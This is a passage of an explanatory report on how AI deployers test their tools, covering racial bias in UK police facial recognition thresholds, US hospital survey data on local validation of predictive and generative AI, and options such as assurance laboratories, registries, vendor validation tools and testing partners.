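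The table shows how often searches for a person who was not in the database produced at least one false match.

| Threshold | Right person found, when present | False match: Black | Asian | White | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
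| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The software gives unrelated Black or Asian faces high similarity scores more often than unrelated white ones, so lowering the threshold adds more false matches for those groups. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black people produced false matches over 100 times as often as searches for white people. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false match in the test and lowered sensitivity by about 7 points.

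At a threshold of 0.9, the software found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people. Raising the threshold greatly reduces the risk to innocent people but leaves a smaller inequality in who the software finds.

The risk is mostly to people whose photographs are in the database, who could become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. How often this happens to each group also depends on whom the police search for. When the laboratory reweighted its results at 0.7 to match arrest figures, Black women's share of the top false matches fell from 37 to 9 per cent, because police arrest relatively few of them. The test used clearer pictures than many security cameras produce and a database less than a hundredth the size of the real one, so the actual false match rates could be considerably higher.

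### Who acted on the result

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent.

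At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a lead instead of 14,000. The forces' complaint has some merit, because poor pictures get lower scores, so a high threshold may lose many more true matches in real cases than it did in the laboratory. But a lead is only useful if it identifies the right person, and the published figures don't show how many of the lost leads did. The council could have found out by rerunning a few hundred solved cases at both settings and counting how often each returned the person responsible.

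The threshold now in use is secret, but the Home Office said that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is probably around 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

The ICO did not learn of this until late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025.

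The Home Office had commissioned the test and bought the software, the council set the threshold, and individual forces ran the searches. Each had some power to act but could point to another body that had more power. The *Bridges* ruling requires a force to get the information and consider it properly, but this doesn't resolve the problem, because the police could argue that they did so before choosing the lower threshold. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

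The official response relied heavily on human review. A trained user and an investigating officer must both check every potential match, and the police reissued guidance reminding them to do so. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Review surely catches many errors, but the laboratory did not test how many. The Court of Appeal had also already refused to accept human review as a substitute for knowing whether the software is biased. In early 2026, Wilding and Booth reported that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after retrospective face recognition software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

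In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm and would test it in early 2026. It said the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", but someone will still have to choose those settings and keep them if forces complain again that they are getting fewer leads. The Home Office also said it had asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the current algorithm.

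## How often deployers test and who can test for them

The best evidence on how often deployers skip a local test comes from surveys of US hospitals. The failures at Rite Aid, Supply Ontario and Essex Police are too few to show this, and they came to light because regulators, auditors or researchers looked into them.

### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association asks hospitals every year about their computer systems. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that about 65 per cent used predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias.

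The federal health IT office's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 82 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024, up slightly from 80 per cent in 2023. The share that had tested all or most of their models rose more, from 63 to 71 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from hospitals that already tested a few models and began to test more. Nong's figure of 61 per cent for 2023 seems to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so it should be compared with the 63 per cent rather than the 82 per cent.

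| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Users that tested all or most models for accuracy, 2023 | Same, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital group | 86% | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% |
| Large | 96% | 65% | 74% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 61% | 65% |
| Urban | 81% | 65% | 75% |
| Rural | 56% | 57% | 60% |
| For-profit | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 55% | 53% |
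| Customer of the leading record vendor | 90% | 69% | 80% |
| Customer of another record vendor | 50% | 53% | 52% |

The figure for independent hospitals is based on roughly 170 that use predictive AI, so its fall from 44 to 41 per cent could easily be due to chance. The 35-point gap between independent hospitals and members of hospital groups is much too large to be due to chance.

Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive AI. Multiplying the columns shows that about 22 per cent of all independent hospitals used it without reporting tests of most of their models, compared with 21 per cent of group members. Patients at the two kinds of hospital were therefore about equally likely to encounter poorly tested AI. Nong said in an interview with Tradeoffs (2025) that hospitals with few resources have "two bad choices": using tools they can't validate, or avoiding AI and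 missing its benefits.

Testing also varies with who built the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023 local tests were more common at hospitals that developed their own models. Nearly four in five hospitals used models from their record vendor, and 24 per cent used no others. The federal brief does not break testing down by who built the model. It shows much more testing among customers of Epic, the leading record vendor, but those customers were also more likely to build their own models (56 per cent, compared with 38 per cent of other vendors' customers). Their staff may have more of the skills that testing requires.

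Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test them than those that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Billing was the fastest-growing use, rising from 36 to 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI in one year. Nong worries more about these administrative tools than about clinical ones. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will miss an appointment, the clinic may double-book the slot and leave the patient five minutes with the doctor. Nong thinks clinical tools have relatively good oversight, and cites the FDA as an example. That seems to overstate the oversight, since Epic released its first sepsis model without FDA review.

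### What a "yes" can mean

The survey asks what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system" for accuracy. The possible answers are all, most, some, few, none and don't know. The question does not specify who ran the test, when, on how many cases or on which version.

Hospitals that tested in very different ways could all truthfully tick "all models". One might have run a six-month silent trial with 250 true cases. Another might have checked 100 old records, of which seven were true cases. A third might belong to a group that tested the models at its main hospital, 200 miles away, before the vendor replaced them. A hospital could also tick the box if its models failed the test and it kept using them.

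The words "or health system" probably raise the figures for hospital groups, because each member can count a test done at another. Counting a shared test may be reasonable for two similar hospitals in one city. But the first Epic sepsis model performed differently across nine hospitals, so a test at one member can be a poor guide to a model's accuracy at another.

The answer "most models" gives every model equal weight, so a hospital with ten models could give that answer after testing seven that handle appointments and bills but not the one that predicts sepsis.

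One person, typically the chief information officer, answers the survey for each hospital. In 2024, 15 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI answered "don't know" about accuracy tests, and at most about 3 per cent answered "none". At some of the hospitals that answered "don't know", a clinical department may have run a test without telling the respondent.

In 2023, 85 per cent of for-profit hospitals said they tested all or most models for accuracy, and 85 per cent said the same for bias. In 2024 both figures were 83 per cent. The matching figures look odd because bias testing was clearly less common than accuracy testing at almost every other type of hospital. A few large chains may have given the same answers for all their hospitals. If so, the 222 for-profit hospitals in the 2024 sample represent far fewer separate decisions about testing.

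About half of the hospitals invited in 2024 took part. The federal researchers adjusted for differences such as size, ownership and region, but could not adjust for the possibility that hospitals with good testing programmes were more willing to reply.

The reported testing rate also depends on which hospitals a study counts. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models ran outside the record system. In this wider group, 66 per cent tested most or all of their models for accuracy. A third did not test most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after launch.

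None of these surveys measures how good a test was, and all of them leave out federal hospitals, such as those run by Veterans Affairs. They also aren't evidence about testing by police forces, shops, banks or employers, which have different staff, rules and reasons to test.

### Whether several accountable bodies are better than one

In 2024, 74 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Hospitals most often named a dedicated AI committee (66 per cent) and department heads (60 per cent). Chang and colleagues compare this to banks' "three lines of defence", in which front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check a model.

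Extra reviewers help only if they do separate work. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30 per cent of faulty models. If their checks are independent, all three will miss only 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three read the same vendor report, they may all miss the same 30 per cent.

The survey doesn't distinguish these cases, because hospitals tick everyone who is accountable but have no question to answer about who runs the test, sets the pass mark or can switch a model off. The federal brief also reports accountability and testing separately, although the same hospitals answered both questions. Researchers with the full data could check whether hospitals with several accountable bodies test more of their models.

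Experience elsewhere suggests that shared accountability often leaves a gap. In Ontario, and with Britain's Police National Database, several public bodies shared responsibility, and each could say that another was responsible. A hospital could avoid this by making one group responsible for producing the error rate and giving another the power to reject the tool. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, urged buyers in November to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

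Having one person in charge isn't necessarily better. Nong interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centres before doing the national study. Some centres had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, while others let one person decide what to use. Leaders at only four of the 13 described considering fairness between groups of patients.

### Generative AI

Most of the testing figures concern predictive models, but hospitals' use of AI has changed quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69 per cent predictive AI. The most common use, at 73 per cent of hospitals, was writing notes from recorded consultations, as Ontario's scribes do.

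Their paper covers adoption, not testing. The survey form, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), included a question on what share of generative tools hospitals had tested on their own data. But its example of accuracy was the "usefulness of generated text", and a doctor could find an inaccurate note very useful, such as one that included a blood test nobody had mentioned. Reported testing of a generative tool is therefore weaker evidence than reported testing of a predictive model's sensitivity.

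The American Hospital Association (2026) kept the same testing questions in its latest form. It also asks whether hospitals use agentic AI, but does not ask separately about testing it.

In 2024, 28 per cent of hospitals that had predictive models but did none of the three checks for most of them were already using generative AI. They made up nearly a quarter of the generative AI users among hospitals with predictive models. Hospitals that did all three checks were as likely to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year as to be using it already, perhaps because they took longer to prepare.

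Small hospitals are catching up in AI adoption. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but they found no significant difference for generative AI. The hospitals least able to run a large test are therefore buying generative tools, whose output takes more human effort to score than predictions do.

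Larger organisations may also lack testing facilities. Pennic (2026) reports in *CCM and KLAS Research Report* that 93 per cent of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. A hospital can test without one if it can export the model's scores, so the second figure doesn't measure how many health systems test their AI.

### Four ways to get help

A deployer that can't test alone has several options. The table describes how each typically works.

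| Option | Data that go in | What comes back | Who pays | How far the result applies locally | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assurance laboratory | Records from the laboratory's partner hospitals | Error rates that buyers can compare across products | Vendors, hospitals or government | Only as far as patients, equipment and settings are similar | It may depend on vendors' fees or have ties to a rival product |
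| Professional registry | Members' AI outputs and final clinical reports | Each member's results beside those of others | Usually members | Directly, for the measures it collects | It may not want to embarrass members or sponsors |
| Vendor's validation tool | The deployer's own scores and outcomes | Error rates and charts for local cases | The vendor supplies the tool and the deployer supplies staff | Directly, if the definitions and settings are right | The vendor chooses the defaults |
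| Larger partner | The partner's records or the small deployer's | A published study or private report | Partner, grants or the small deployer | Well only if the test uses the small deployer's cases | The partner may have built or sold a similar model |

### Independent assurance laboratories

In late 2023, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which later wrote guidance for hospitals with the Joint Commission, proposed a national network of laboratories to test AI products. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes a plan for about 30 labs, chosen to reflect the country's different regions and populations. A hospital could have looked for results from patients like its own before buying a product.

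In October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met to discuss questions that were still open: who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Around that time, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

Charging vendors for testing could compromise a laboratory's independence, and the hospitals that most need its help may not be able to afford it. Public funding would ease both problems, but the Trump administration ruled it out.

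CHAI dropped the network in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that its members wanted help monitoring the tools they already had more than help testing tools before purchase. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

An arrangement CHAI announced in May 2025 comes closest to the original idea. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and Morehouse School of Medicine supplied de-identified patient records to the company BeeKeeper AI, and different vendors' heart failure algorithms can run on those records inside a secure system. The results are better evidence than a vendor's own test because the vendor doesn't choose the patients. But results from two medical schools' records are still a weak guide to an algorithm's accuracy at a rural hospital with older equipment.

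Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that CHAI had certified two laboratories. This is hard to reconcile with Fierce Healthcare's account that CHAI abandoned its promised network, though CHAI could have certified organisations without building the network. Certification also doesn't show how many products a laboratory has tested.

CHAI turned instead to partner companies that help hospitals manage AI after launch. Mara Lederman of Signal1, one of the partners, said hospitals won't be able to manage with their existing processes as they go from 50 AI tools to 100 and then 300. The Stanford audit of two end-of-life care models took 115 person-hours. At that rate, auditing 300 tools once a year would take 17,250 hours, the full-time work of more than nine people. Software can do much of the counting, but somebody still has to establish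 the right answers.

### The political dispute over the laboratories

Start-ups were the first to object to the laboratories. Reader (2024) reported in March that the start-ups and their investors had played no part in the planning and feared the laboratories would unfairly benefit the organisations running them. CHAI's members included Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, and its board chair was president of the Mayo Clinic Platform, Mayo's digital health business.

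Four Republicans in Congress took up the complaint in a letter quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They warned that the laboratories would lead to "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. The Biden administration had favoured an industry-led network because the FDA lacked the staff and resources to examine so many products. Its health department also expected that testing would have to account for local conditions.

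In October 2025, two Trump administration officials, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA head Marty Makary, accused CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body and wrote that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition soon afterwards. CHAI had abandoned the network months before the officials' criticism, so that criticism can't have caused the network's collapse, though the earlier criticism may have contributed.

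The critics had a good argument against letting large companies and hospitals control which products reach the market. Some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, which adds to the concern. The argument is much weaker against voluntary tests by laboratories that publish their methods and funding. Without such tests, a small hospital comparing two products has to rely more on vendors' own figures.

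New efforts have started since then, but most concern guidance and process. Olsen's *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Joint Commission leaders described a new AI certification meant to suit both major health systems and small rural clinics. A hospital could have sound procedures and still use an inaccurate tool. PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) reports that in July CHAI began a programme to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI. ECRI plans to work with the FDA on tracking AI devices in hospitals, but in November it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method.

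States are also setting up "sandboxes" for testing health care AI. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2 December 2026), Anderson sees the lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy, as the industry's biggest obstacle. The laboratories were supposed to provide that proof.

### Professional registries

A registry collects results from many deployers and lets each compare its own with the others'. The American College of Radiology runs an AI registry called Assess-AI, which compares the software's findings with radiologists' reports.

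Suppose a department uses software that flags bleeding on brain scans. For each scan, it sends the registry the software's output, the radiologist's conclusion and details such as the scanner model. The registry reports that the software flagged 80 per cent of the bleeds that the department's radiologists found, compared with 92 per cent at other hospitals using the same version. The department could have calculated the 80 per cent by testing alone, but it would not have known that other hospitals were doing better. With that comparison, the department could check whether its scanner or settings caused the difference.

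The radiologist's report is a convenient but imperfect reference standard. If radiologists find 94 of 100 patients with a bleed and the software flags 86 of those 94, the registry will show a sensitivity of 91 per cent. If the software also missed the six that radiologists missed, its true sensitivity is 86 per cent. The bias can be larger if radiologists see the software's output before they write their reports.

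Pooling makes the average more precise, but a small member hospital may still contribute too few bleeds to judge its own result. A registry also can't help a hospital choose a product that no member has used yet. CHAI lists a model registry among its current projects. It also has a separate group working on sepsis, which members would first have to agree on how to define.

Counting how often a registry's reports led a department to change a threshold, fix a scanner or stop using a tool would measure its success better than counting its members or scans.

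### Validation tools from the vendor

Some vendors give customers software for testing a model on their own records. Epic, for example, offers Seismometer, an open-source tool. The hospital supplies the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, and the software calculates measures such as sensitivity at each threshold and compares groups of patients. This saves programming time and keeps the records at the hospital.

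Because the cases are local, the result can be more relevant than a laboratory's, but it depends on choices the hospital may not notice. For example, the measured accuracy of Epic's second sepsis model depended heavily on how sepsis was defined and whether researchers counted patients or predictions. If a vendor's tool defaulted to the option that gave the higher accuracy, a hospital could test in good faith and still get a misleading result.

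Open code reduces this risk because outsiders can inspect and change the calculations. The hospital should still choose the definition, threshold and time window itself, and have clinicians check a sample of the outcomes.

Toolkits can come from sources other than the vendor. Nigam Shah of Stanford told Stanford HAI that companies have an "economic imperative to learn the model once and sell it 10 times", even though it may not work well at a new site. Shah wants hospitals to insist on shared procedures, such as playbooks and software, for training and evaluating models locally. The University of Chicago's playbook for finding bias in algorithms is one example. Shared procedures reduce the vendor's influence over the test, but a hospital still needs enough cases and someone who can follow them.

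### Testing by a larger partner

Larger hospitals have produced much of the best evidence on vendors' models. Michigan's 2021 test of Epic's first sepsis model gave hundreds of other customers a reason to check it, and they paid nothing for the result. The test used Michigan's own patients, so a small hospital could learn from it what to look for but not its own error rate.

A partner can do more by analysing the small hospital's records, as Duke's researchers did when they tested Sepsis Watch on patients in Ohio. The two need a privacy agreement, and someone at the small hospital has to extract the data. That test also shows the likely conflict of interest, because Duke had built the model and some of the researchers had a commercial stake in it. A small hospital would be safer with a partner that neither built the product nor competes with its vendor.

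A hospital group can give its members this help permanently, which may explain part of their advantage in the surveys. A central team can write one test plan and run it at every hospital, but the work counts as local testing only if the team reports each hospital's result separately.

Independent hospitals have no such team. Nong suggests copying the regional extension centres, which gave practical help to hospitals and clinics adopting electronic records and were especially useful to those with few resources. Richwine and colleagues think the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could also help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI.

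At the Stanford rate of about 58 hours per model, a regional centre with five full-time analysts could complete roughly 155 audits a year, enough to cover three models at each of 50 small hospitals. Unlike a vendor, the centre would have no product to sell, but it would still need clinicians to judge the cases.
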